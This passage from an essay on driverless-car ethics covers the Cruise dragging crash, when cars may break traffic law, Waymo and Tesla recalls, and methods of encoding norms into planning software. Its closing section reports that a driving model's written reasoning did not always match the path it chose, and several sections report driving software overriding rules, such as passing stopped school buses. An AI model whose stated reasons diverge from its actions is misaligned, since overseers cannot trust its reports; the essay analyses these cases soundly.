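Pulling over is sensible after a minor scrape with another car, but a careful driver who has hit a pedestrian and doesn't know where she is gets out and looks before moving the car again. A driverless car can't do that, so it has to stay still until someone else has checked. Reaction-time models and following distances don't cover this requirement, and it applies no matter who was to blame for the first impact. People hardly ever make the mistake of moving the car without checking, so a driverless car that makes it can fall below the careful driver standard even if it outperforms the average driver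 in most situations.

The second failure was the company's. Cruise staff showed regulators video of the crash the next day but did not tell them that the car had dragged the woman. According to a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, staff meant the video to show the dragging, but connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing all of it. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24, and Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days later. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

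The duty to report honestly falls on people, so no improvement to the planner could have prevented this second failure. That duty matters more for driverless cars than for ordinary ones. The police can question the driver after an ordinary crash, but after a driverless one the company holds most of the evidence, and the same software runs in all its other cars. Regulators who don't know that a car has dragged someone can't stop the rest of the fleet from doing the same. The British act makes it a crime for the responsible company to withhold safety information from the government or give it false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

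## Obeying traffic law and the cases for breaking it

Careful drivers sometimes break traffic law, for example by crossing a solid line to give a cyclist room or putting two wheels on the pavement to let an ambulance through. A driverless car held to the same standard of care might therefore have to break the law too, and someone would have to decide when.

Obeying traffic law is clearly not enough to make driving ethical. Passing an ice-cream van at 30 mph is legal but careless. A car that stops in its lane because its software can't interpret the scene ahead may obey every rule about lights, lines and speed and still hold up a fire engine. It is harder to say whether ethical driving must always be legal.

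### Why cars should obey the law

Traffic rules let strangers predict each other. A pedestrian can step off the kerb when the light changes without knowing anything about the drivers, because cars stop at red. Four of the experts Suryana and colleagues interviewed for their 2025 study regarded following traffic law as a moral baseline, partly because it makes a car's behaviour easier to predict.

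The rules also settle disagreements. A speed limit is a compromise between people who want to travel quickly and people who live beside the road. Perhaps neither group got the limit it wanted, but both could vote and complain to the council. A company that programs its cars to drive 10 mph over the limit overrides that compromise without asking anyone. This objection holds even if the limit is too low.

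Companies are also badly placed to grant themselves exceptions, because they earn more from faster trips and each exception applies to a whole fleet.

Police tolerate small violations by human drivers, and much of that tolerance exists because people can't watch the speedometer all the time. A computer can, which weakens the argument that it is unfair to hold driverless cars to the letter of the law when police are lenient with people.

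### Why they might break it

Almost everyone thinks a car should cross a painted line to avoid hitting a child. Many legal systems have a defence of necessity, which allows someone to break a rule to prevent a clearly greater harm. But the maker of a driverless car has to decide about such cases in advance, as it does with unavoidable collisions.

A second argument appeals to the purpose of a rule. In 1958, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller argued about a rule banning vehicles from a park. Fuller asked whether it would stop veterans from putting a wartime truck on a pedestal there as a memorial. The truck may fall under the rule's wording but probably not its purpose. Similarly, a full stop at an empty junction with a clear view seems to protect nobody. But traffic rules exist partly because drivers are bad at judging when a junction is empty, and a driver who stops only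 when it seems necessary is relying on the judgement that the stop sign was meant to replace.

The third argument is that driving differently from everyone else can be dangerous. In the early years of testing in California, the most common crash in the companies' reports was a human driver rear-ending the test car. The driver behind is usually at fault, but a passenger in the car ahead can still suffer a neck injury.

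### A solid line and a slow cyclist

Suppose the car from the first example is behind the same cyclist, but the centre line is now solid. To pass with a safe gap, the car would have to go well over the line. Passing inside the lane would leave only 10 centimetres and is by far the most dangerous option. The planner should therefore give the safe gap priority over the line, which means the car must either cross the line or wait.

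If the solid line continues for 500 metres, staying behind at 15 km/h instead of driving at 30 delays the passenger by one minute. Road authorities mostly paint solid lines where drivers can't see far enough to overtake, or where there is a hazard such as a hidden junction, so an oncoming lane that looks empty may not be safe.

Some laws already deal with this case. In Britain, a driver may cross a solid white line to overtake a bicycle travelling at 10 mph (16 km/h) or less, if it is necessary and the road is clear. The cyclist in the example just qualifies. Pennsylvania also lets drivers cross a double yellow line to pass a bicycle when it is safe. In such places, the legislature has authorised the car to cross the line to give the cyclist room. Elsewhere, the car should stay well behind the bicycle and pull over where there is room to let the drivers behind it pass.

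Most of the experts who gave Suryana and colleagues an opinion on this would disagree. The researchers invited 35 specialists in automated driving, and 18 took part, 12 from universities and six from industry. They first asked open questions about what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, and sorted the answers into 13 kinds of reasons, including safety, legal compliance, fairness, comfort, efficiency and emissions. They then showed a video in which an automated car catches up with a cyclist on a road with a double yellow line. The car's passenger is a commuter with an important meeting, the cyclist is going half as fast as the car, and the oncoming lane is empty.

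Only one expert, who was also the only participant specialising in the law of automated vehicles, said the car should stay behind the cyclist. At least six said it should overtake, even though this might be illegal. They argued that following could frustrate the passenger and other drivers, make the cyclist nervous, disrupt traffic and increase emissions. Suryana and colleagues conclude that the experts treated safety as non-negotiable but legal compliance as conditional.

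The study is more useful for the reasons experts gave than for how many took each side. The researchers asked what would happen next, so opinions about what *should* happen came only from people who volunteered them. They also recruited many of the participants through their own professional networks. Five experts expected the human driver to take over and overtake, which can't happen in a robotaxi. Experts also used safety to support opposite conclusions, with one thinking it safer to stay behind and another thinking it safer to keep traffic moving. Expert 11 appears both as an advocate of strict rule-following and among those who wanted the car to overtake the bicycle, which may be a coding error or a sign that people apply their principles less strictly in a concrete case.

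Most of the reasons for overtaking are also too weak to justify breaking a safety rule. The car can make the cyclist less nervous by dropping back, and a passenger's meeting doesn't justify putting oncoming drivers at risk. If the experts are right that a short, careful crossing is usually safer for everyone, that is a good argument for changing the law, as Britain and Pennsylvania have done.

### Traffic that is speeding

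One of the experts in the study thought automated cars should match the prevailing speed when keeping to the limit would increase the risk, as it might if the limit is 100 km/h and most cars are doing 115. In 2014, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, similarly told reporters that its test cars could exceed the limit by up to 10 mph if the surrounding traffic was going faster.

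The best-known evidence for this is a 1964 study of American rural highways by David Solomon, who found that cars travelling well below or well above the average speed crashed more often. But later researchers pointed out that many of the slow cars were slowing to turn. Australian studies from around 2000 found that crash risk rose steeply above the average speed but did not rise below it.

Speeding also increases the distance a car needs to stop. Under hard braking, that distance is about 48 metres from 100 km/h and 64 from 115. Drivers in the European Union already cope with trucks whose limiters hold them to about 90 km/h, so a driverless car doing 100 in the slow lane would not be unusually slow.

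In this case the car should obey the speed limit and keep to the slow lane. If the limit is unreasonable, the road authority should raise it. A car might still briefly exceed the limit to avoid a collision, but that is ordinary necessity and doesn't depend on what other drivers are doing. As driverless cars become more common, their speed will also increasingly determine the prevailing speed.

### An ambulance behind the car

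A driverless car is waiting in a narrow street with an ambulance behind it, and the ambulance can get through only if the car puts two wheels on the pavement. Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers should make way for emergency vehicles, but they should also obey traffic signs and avoid mounting the kerb. The advice about the kerb is sensible because people on the pavement don't expect a car there, and a blind person may not notice it in time.

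A driverless car may break the ban on driving on the pavement to let an ambulance pass, as long as it doesn't endanger people there. The car should first try to move forward to a wider spot. If it can't, it could mount the kerb at walking pace, provided its sensors cover the whole stretch of pavement and show that it is empty. Lawmakers could authorise this in advance, or an emergency worker could do so on the spot.

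Emergency workers need a way to reach a car with no driver, and California now requires one. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override so they can move a car themselves. Thirty seconds is still a long delay for an ambulance carrying a patient. For larger incidents, local emergency officials can declare a zone off limits, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. This power is probably more useful because it keeps cars out of responders' way.

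Texas has acted for the same reason. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that robotaxis had blocked first responders, and that new state regulations require licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets.

### An officer's hand signals

Traffic law in most countries gives a police officer's directions precedence over lights and signs, so a car breaks no law by going through a red light when an officer waves it on. The difficulty for the car is recognising the officer and understanding the gesture.

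Waymo recalled its software in November 2026 after a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car had followed the officer's directions, but something then briefly hid the officer from view before the collision. A human driver knows that an order to wait still applies when a van hides the person who gave it. Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6.

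Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what happens if the person who waves a car through a red light isn't a police officer. The car could reasonably treat signals to stop and signals to go differently. It can stop for almost anyone who holds up a hand, because a mistake usually causes only a delay, though remote staff should be able to get it moving if someone is harassing the passenger. It should go through a red light only if the way is clear and it can identify the person waving as an officer or other authorised person.

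Police also give directions without hand signals. In a rolling roadblock, a patrol car weaves slowly across all lanes with its lights on to hold traffic back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that a Waymo car in California tried to pass a patrol car doing this and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it. The day before, three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction zone.

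California then banned Waymo from the state's freeways, Kelety (2026) reported on November 17 in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered construction zones. Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide, less than four months after resuming it. In a second recall, it reported eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, none of which caused a collision or injury. Each recall covers 4,488 cars, apparently the entire fleet. Waymo has not yet found a way to keep its cars out of closed lanes, so they remain off freeways.

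### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

In the United States, a school bus picking up or dropping off children flashes red lights and extends a stop arm. On most roads, traffic in both directions must then stop and stay stopped, because children may cross in front of the bus. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped for these buses and then drove past them while the signals were still on.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had a feature to keep cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release that reached most cars in mid-September changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to clear the road, so a norm that makes sense for ambulances overrode the stricter norm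 of waiting for school buses, which protects children.

NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, 2025, prompted by media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo updated all its cars between November 5 and 17 so that moving out of the way no longer took priority over waiting for the bus. In December it formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

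Austin's school district counted 19 violations by Waymo cars. In one, a car drove on while a student was crossing the road. The district asked Waymo not to operate when children were travelling to and from school, and Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked the company whether it had complied.

The problem continued after the update. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past. The fault lay in the worker's false answer, not in the planner's rules. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus at that stop.

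On November 9, 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of happened after the update. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the new inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo says it has not received a school bus citation since March. This is encouraging, though citations depend on someone recording the violation.

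No exception makes sense here. The rule protects children who may be hidden behind a bus, and waiting takes perhaps a minute. If an ambulance needs to get past, its crew can speak to the bus driver, who can see where the children are.

### Tesla's rolling stops

Waymo never intended its cars to pass school buses, but Tesla did intend its cars to roll through stop signs. In October 2020 it added a "rolling stop" to Full Self-Driving Beta, a Level 2 system whose human driver had to watch the road. At junctions where every road has a stop sign, the car could drive through at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping first. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists the conditions:

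- The driver had enabled the function.
- The junction was an all-way stop.
- The car was travelling below 5.6 mph.
- The software detected no relevant moving cars nearby.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby.
- The car had sufficient visibility.
- Every road into the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a full stop. Tesla met with NHTSA twice in January 2022, and ten days after the first meeting it decided to disable the function in all 53,822 cars. The company knew of no crashes or injuries.

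The extra danger was probably small, since a car doing 5.6 mph can stop within half a metre once it brakes. But two of the conditions depend on the software detecting everyone nearby, and a full stop matters most when the software has missed someone. The pedestrians it might miss also had no say in the owner's choice of setting.

Idaho's legislature has allowed cyclists to treat stop signs as yield signs since 1982, but bicycles can do much less damage than cars. Tesla made its own exception for cars without any state's authorisation. NHTSA was right to object, even though the function was more cautious than many human drivers.

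Disabling the rolling-stop feature did not prevent every rolling stop. In February 2023, Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with the software after pressure from regulators. According to Fortune (2023), the problems included incomplete stops and failures to follow speed limits.

### How police cite a car without a driver

Traffic tickets normally go to drivers. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo car that had made an illegal U-turn, but could not write a ticket because it had no driver. Texas had avoided this problem in 2017 by treating the owner of the automated driving system as the operator under traffic law.

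On July 1, 2026, California began letting police officers issue a "notice of AV noncompliance" to a driverless car's manufacturer, as *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* explains. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer can deliver the notice by leaving it with the registration papers in the car and telling the remote operator, by handing it to a company representative at the scene, or by sending it to the company. The company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review because the car seemed to put someone in danger.

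The DMV then investigates and decides what the company must fix. If the company can't fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, according to The Washington Times (2026). It can also limit a fleet's size, operating area and speed, and the weather it drives in. These powers suit driverless cars better than fines do. A fine of a few hundred dollars would mean little to Alphabet, but a single notice can reveal a fault in every car that runs the same software.

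The procedure depends on the company forwarding complaints about itself. The company can lose its permit if it doesn't, but the procedure would be more reliable if the police also sent a copy directly to the DMV. Officers will also miss most violations, as they do with human drivers.

### Published exceptions and learned ones

Tesla's rolling stop was easy to deal with because engineers had written the exception in advance, so NHTSA could discuss its exact conditions and Tesla could switch it off. A planner that learns from recordings of human drivers may pick up rolling stops without anyone having written them, which leaves no list of conditions to consult. Testers can find examples of the behaviour but can't easily find its limits. Recordings of the Austin bus stop would show such a planner five human drivers passing a school bus with its lights flashing.

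Such behaviour may also be harder to remove. In mid-2026, Waymo issued a recall because its cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. One cause was that the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman asks whether a switch to end-to-end machine learning explains why the company's quick fixes kept failing, but has no answer.

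As a practical test, the maker should be able to state in advance which rule the car will break, under what conditions, for whose benefit, and which public authority has agreed. If that statement is public, other road users know what to expect and can object. Rule-breaking that the maker can't account for in this way is a defect, even if it has done no harm so far. A general exception letting a car cross a line to avoid hitting someone if the other lane is clear would cover most real emergencies, so the list of exceptions need not be long.

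Cars with learned planners can pass this test if a separate check rejects any violation that isn't on the list. But a published exception can still be unsafe. Waymo's feature for priority vehicles had caused no known trouble with school buses until an update changed the predictions it relied on. A company therefore has to retest its exceptions whenever it changes the software they depend on.

Recordings of human drivers are still useful as evidence about the rules. If most careful drivers cross the solid line at a particular bend to give cyclists room, the company can show the recordings to the road authority, which may know of a hidden driveway that explains the line or may decide to repaint it.

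## Writing norms into driving software

Few people would dispute that cars should leave cyclists enough room, but a planner compares trajectories using positions, speeds and probabilities, so someone has to translate that norm into quantities. Whoever does so must settle questions that the norm leaves open, several of which matter to cyclists.

### From a sentence to a specification

"Cyclist" clearly covers someone riding a bicycle, but it may not cover a child on a balance bike, someone on an e-scooter, or a person pushing a bicycle, as Elaine Herzberg was. A cautious engineer would include all of them, because leaving a scooter too much room does little harm.

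Engineers have to turn "enough room" into a distance for every speed. Britain's Highway Code advises at least 1.5 metres at up to 30 mph and more at higher speeds, without specifying how much more. German law requires 1.5 metres in towns and 2 metres elsewhere. A simple rule for a planner would be 1.5 metres up to 50 km/h, rising steadily to 2 metres at 80 km/h. Engineers also have to decide which part of the bicycle or rider to measure to. In the example from the first section, measuring to the bicycle's wheel instead of the rider's elbow would bring the car 30 centimetres closer.

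Sensor errors also affect how much room the car should aim to leave. If the car's estimate of the gap has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, a car that aims for exactly 1.5 metres will pass too close half the time. Aiming for 1.7 metres reduces this to about one pass in 44. The rule should apply only when the car is overtaking. Otherwise, a car stuck in a traffic jam would break it whenever a cyclist rode past.

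In *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025) propose a way to find out what "too closely" means to cyclists. Developers model a car that gives little weight to cyclists' comfort, use a computer to search for legal manoeuvres that might still bother a cyclist, and show these to real cyclists with different lighting and road surfaces. The cyclists' answers might show that they care about splashing water or noise as well as distance.

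Exceptions come next. One notation for them comes from research on social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules, or SLEEC rules for short. Each rule has a default followed by "unless" clauses:

- If the car is overtaking a cyclist, keep the required gap,
- unless the road is too narrow for that gap, in which case stay behind,
- unless the cyclist has stopped and is waving the car past, in which case pass at walking pace with at least 1 metre.

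*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the last clause whose condition holds takes priority, so the order of the clauses is part of the norm. If a cyclist on a narrow road stops and waves, the car passes slowly. If an engineer swapped the two "unless" clauses, the car would keep waiting behind the stationary cyclist.

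Some exceptions also require a risk estimate. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, discuss speeding and mounting the pavement, and point out that a car allowed to break a rule for safety must compare the risks of complying and not complying. Any error in those estimates becomes an error in applying the exception.

The last step is to decide what happens when the car cannot keep the gap. A cyclist may swerve around a pothole while the car is alongside, leaving 1.1 metres instead of the required 1.5. If the software records only whether the car has broken the rule, 1.1 metres counts the same as 10 centimetres, and nothing in the score makes the planner move away. Squaring the shortfall and multiplying it by its duration gives closer passes more weight. Two seconds at 1.1 metres then score 0.32 (0.4 squared, times 2), while half a second at 30 centimetres scores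 0.72. Without squaring, the scores would be 0.8 and 0.6, and the planner would choose the brief, close pass even though it is worse.

Avoiding such situations is better still. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews planners that prepare for several possible futures at once. While it is unclear what another road user will do, the planner follows a path that suits every possibility and keeps a separate continuation ready for each. A car using such a planner would start to overtake a cyclist approaching a parked van only if it could still drop back should the cyclist move out.

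### Costs and constraints

Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, liken two ways of putting a norm into a planner to two ethical theories. Minimising a cost function resembles consequentialism, which judges actions by their results. Constraints resemble deontological ethics, which holds people to certain rules even when breaking them would have better results. Thornton, Pan and colleagues (2017), in *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control*, applied these ideas to vehicle control. Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, tested different design choices in a real car on a blocked two-lane road with a double yellow line. On such a road, a car that treats the line as a constraint has to stop, while one that treats it as a cost can go around the obstruction.

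In a cost function, the cyclist's gap becomes one term in a sum:

cost = w₁ × delay + w₂ × (shortfall in the gap)² + w₃ × risk of injury

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set the exchange rate between the terms. With the US government values mentioned earlier, one death counts the same as about 700,000 hours of delay. If a fleet saved each passenger one minute by passing cyclists more closely, the time saved would outweigh one extra death after about 42 million rides. Weighing deaths against delay isn't absurd, since speed limits involve similar trade-offs. But people who want cars to leave cyclists enough room don't usually mean that cars may pass more closely if this saves passengers enough time in total.

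If the weight on safety were a thousand times larger, the added risk of death that justifies a 20-second wait would fall from about 1 in 130 million to 1 in 130 billion. No prediction model can estimate such small probabilities, so random errors would largely determine whether the car passed. Gerdes and Thornton add that the mathematics can become unstable when one cost is far larger than the rest, which may produce abrupt or extreme steering.

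They recommend constraints for norms with a clear priority, such as avoiding collisions however sharply the car has to steer. If a minimum gap is a constraint, the planner discards every trajectory that comes too close, no matter how much time it would save.

Constraints may rule out every action open to the car, which still has to do something. If the cyclist swerves while the car is alongside on a road with a solid line, staying in position breaks the constraint on the gap, and moving further over breaks the one on the line. Even hard braking leaves the car too close for a moment. Gerdes and Thornton note that each added constraint makes such a conflict more likely.

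A common remedy is a soft constraint, which the car must satisfy if any trajectory allows it. If none does, violating the constraint carries a very high penalty. Engineers can rank soft constraints by giving some of them higher penalties than others. This works, but the choice of trajectory then depends on these weights just when someone may be in danger, so they need as much scrutiny as the weights in an ordinary cost function.

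*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* proposes a separate procedure for dilemmas. The car has three duties: not to endanger its passengers' lives, not to endanger other road users' lives, and to follow traffic law. If every available action would break at least one of these duties, the car faces a dilemma and switches to ethical deliberation. This rule identifies when ordinary planning has failed, but it groups easy cases with hard ones. A car that can avoid a child only by crossing a painted line faces a dilemma by this definition, though hardly anyone doubts that it should cross the line.

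### Rulebooks

Ranking the rules settles the case of the child and the painted line. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) developed a way to do this for self-driving cars at nuTonomy, a Boston company, and describe it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. A rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score, which is zero if the car complies fully. A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities between some or all of them. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x scores worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which x scores better.

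The table applies three rules to two ways of passing the cyclist from the first example, assuming that neither leads to a collision.

| Rule | A: pass within the lane | B: pass with a safe gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid collisions | 0 | 0 |
| Keep 1.5 m from cyclists (shortfall in metres) | 1.4 | 0 |
| Stay behind the solid line (metres over it) | 0 | 1.4 |

Suppose the gap rule ranks above the line rule. B is worse on the line but better on the higher-ranked gap, so B is at least as good as A. A is worse on the gap, and the two options tie on the only higher rule, so A is not as good as B. The car therefore crosses the line. If the line rule ranks above the gap rule, by the same reasoning the car squeezes past with 10 centimetres to spare.

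If the rulebook doesn't rank the gap and the line against each other, neither A nor B is at least as good as the other. Censi and colleagues consider this an advantage, because it leaves developers free to decide details that nobody else cares about. They would like national regulations, based on public debate, to set the priorities, and developers to complete the ranking. But cyclists care very much about how the gap ranks against the line, and a regulator who left that open would be letting the company decide. Completing the ranking takes a lot of work, since 20 rules make 190 pairs to settle.

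A complete ranking also has the opposite fault to a cost function, because it allows no trade-offs between rules. If the car can also wait behind the cyclist, and a rule against delay is added at the bottom of the list, the car waits however far the solid line continues, because waiting breaks none of the three higher rules. If the rule against delay instead ranks above the rule about the line, the car crosses the line to save one second. For the car to cross only when the cyclist is very slow and the view ahead is clear, someone has to write those conditions into the rule about the line.

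Strict priority is especially worrying when it concerns blame. In one example, Censi and colleagues rank avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding those that someone else would cause. This sensibly makes a car hit an object in its lane rather than an oncoming vehicle if it must hit one of them. But the same ranking would make a car accept a severe crash that was another driver's fault to avoid a slight bump that was its own fault, whereas a careful driver would choose the bump.

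Rulebooks make it easier to adapt a car to a new country. Censi and colleagues prove that developers can add a priority, merge rules of equal rank, or add a new rule at the bottom without reversing any of the rulebook's existing preferences. This guarantee does not cover rules added higher up, where important norms usually belong. A rule about stopped school buses, for example, has to go near the top, so the company must recheck how it affects everything below it.

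Censi and colleagues also suggest learning some numbers from data, such as the minimum clearance around obstacles, so that a car fits in with local driving habits. They argue that this can't compromise safety as long as the safety rules rank higher. Their argument is reasonable for parked cars, but the clearance around cyclists is itself a safety rule, and driving data show how much room drivers leave, which may be less than cyclists need.

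### Temporal logic

Some norms concern the order of events, such as waiting until a school bus has switched off its signals. Temporal logic can express them exactly by adding operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The arrow below means "if … then":

- always (the car is overtaking a cyclist → the gap is at least the required gap)
- always (a bus ahead is signalling → the car stays stopped until the signals are off)

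A computer can automatically check a planned or recorded trajectory against such formulas. This is useful because, according to *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles*, companies interpret the many ambiguous expressions in traffic laws differently, so their cars behave differently.

Zheng and colleagues use temporal logic to make the rules depend on the situation. In each kind of situation, the car must always stay within a set of states that are safe for that situation. When something blocks the view, for example, the set is smaller than on an open road because someone may be hidden. The car only has to satisfy the whole formula with a probability of at least 1 − ε, and someone has to choose the acceptable risk ε.

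The formulas' weakness is that they depend on accurate sensor data. An "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false. If the software mistakes a cyclist for an unknown object, the car can pass 30 centimetres away while the formula about cyclists remains true. In the crash that killed Herzberg, the software kept changing its classification of what was ahead, so a rule of this kind might never have applied for long.

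One remedy is to apply the rule to anything that could be a person, unless the software is, say, 99% sure that it isn't. The guarantee then depends on the software being wrong only one time in a hundred when it is 99% sure. In their review, Zheng and colleagues find that engineers typically use formal guarantees to manage physical hazards but still rely heavily on testing to handle unfamiliar objects and situations.

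### Supervising a planner

Engineers can add a second program that monitors a planner instead of rebuilding the planner around a norm. In runtime enforcement, this program checks the machine's next action against a set of rules and changes the action if necessary. De Sanctis and colleagues built such a program, with nine SLEEC rules, for a robot that helps people with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. For example, when a patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient has done too few repetitions, it encourages them instead, and if the exercises have caused physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

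The researchers tested the program in simulation and on a real robot. It kept the robot within its rules and added almost no computing time, and they could change the rules without rebuilding the rest of the system. These results are encouraging, but a car is a harder case. The robot chooses between a few separate actions and often has seconds to spare. A program that rejects a car's trajectory has a fraction of a second to supply another one that the car can physically drive. De Sanctis and colleagues also leave severe physical problems to the robot's main software. A car's emergency braking should likewise not depend on a list of social rules.

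Software can also check rules for conflicts before anyone uses them. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that did this for a network of medical sensors worn on the body. The tool found a situation in which a patient's new privacy setting required the system to stop outdoor monitoring while another rule required it to continue. A similar check might have revealed that Waymo's rule about making way for priority vehicles could conflict with its rule about waiting for school buses, but it would not have detected the changed predictions that triggered the conflict on the road.

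*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that supervises an automated car as it overtakes a cyclist. The program continuously scores the car between 0 and 1 from the points of view of a policymaker, the driver and the cyclist. The policymaker's score falls when the car enters the oncoming lane, and the driver's score falls when the car has followed the cyclist closely for more than 10 seconds. The cyclist's score depends on how close the car is and for how long. If any score falls below 0.7, the car's planner has to look for a new trajectory and may temporarily relax the rule against entering the oncoming lane.

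In simulation, the unsupervised car stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With supervision, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after about 11.5 seconds. The car then overtook and arrived after 18 seconds.

The result depends heavily on how the researchers convert behaviour into scores. By their formula, a car 1.4 metres over the centre line still scores 0.76 for legal compliance, which is above the limit, but spending less than 12 seconds behind a bicycle is enough to fail the driver. Probably nobody agreed to that balance, and it is hard to see without working through the formulas.

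In a companion paper, *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) use similar scores to compare four options: overtaking with a small, medium or large gap, and staying behind. Oddly, when all three points of view had equal weight, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Small changes in the weights could change which option scored highest.

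The cyclist's score probably explains why the smallest gap won. In the first paper, that score starts to fall when the car is within 8 metres. If the second paper uses the same distance, widening the gap from 10 centimetres to 1.5 metres raises the closeness part of the score only from 0.21 to 0.27, so leaving more room adds little to the score. A function meant to prevent anyone's interests from being ignored can't change which option wins for a given set of weights, because it multiplies all four options' scores by the same number.

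Suryana and colleagues say that they are using their method to reveal such tensions, not to endorse breaking the law. The method makes the trade-offs easier to inspect. But a score labelled "cyclist" doesn't guarantee that the software gives due weight to cyclists' interests, and one would have to check the score against what cyclists say.

### Training a norm in

A planner can also learn a norm by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, software tries many actions and receives numerical rewards, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) adds a limit on risk. The software learns to choose a target speed and a sideways position on the road, and conventional programs turn these into a smooth path. Each choice receives an ethical risk score based on the Munich planner's measure of risk.

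The method for enforcing the limit solves this problem:

maximise over π, minimise over λ ≥ 0: J(π) − λ × (D(π) − η)

Here π is the driving policy, J its expected reward for driving well, D its expected total ethical cost, and η the limit on that cost. While the cost is above the limit, training increases λ, which penalizes risk more heavily. When the cost is below the limit, λ falls. Engineers therefore choose how much risk is acceptable, and training finds how heavily to weigh risk against progress. This is better than guessing the weights, because the public can debate a limit more easily than a weight.

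Dangerous moments are rare in normal traffic, so Li and Okhrin's software replays them more often during training. They tested it on recordings of real traffic and report that it reduced ethical risk compared with other methods while still driving well. To calculate the risk to pedestrians and cyclists, the software used their actual recorded paths with some random noise added. This made the test easier than real driving, where a car has to predict those paths.

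The limit also applies to an average, so a policy can meet it by giving most cyclists plenty of room and a few very little. Each cyclist has a claim to enough room, so a learned policy still needs a check on every pass.

### When one network does the driving

If a single learned model turns camera images directly into a path, it may contain no variable for the distance to a cyclist, so engineers would have nothing to attach a weight or constraint to. They can still try to influence the model through its training data, or check the path it produces.

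*Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio, 2023) points out that a model that imitates human drivers also learns to break the laws they break. Developers could delete every pass closer than 1.5 metres when preparing the recordings it learns from. But many of those passes probably happened on narrow streets, so the model would have the fewest examples for the streets where it most needs them. Replacing the close passes with examples of waiting would be better. Even then, nobody can be sure what the model will do on a street unlike any in the recordings.

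Some newer models explain their driving in words. Wayve's LINGO-2, from 2024, comments on its driving and can follow instructions in plain language. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, described in October 2025, writes a short explanation of the situation before it produces a path. With such a model, one could state the norm in English, and the model might write "cyclist ahead, no room to pass, stay behind".

That text is useful evidence, but it may not determine the path. Nvidia reported that extra training improved the consistency between the model's reasoning and its actions by 37%, so the two evidently did not always match before. Engineers can test the connection by changing the written reason and seeing whether the path changes too. A simple program can also detect contradictions between the two, such as when the model writes that it will leave 1.5 metres but its path leaves 90 centimetres.

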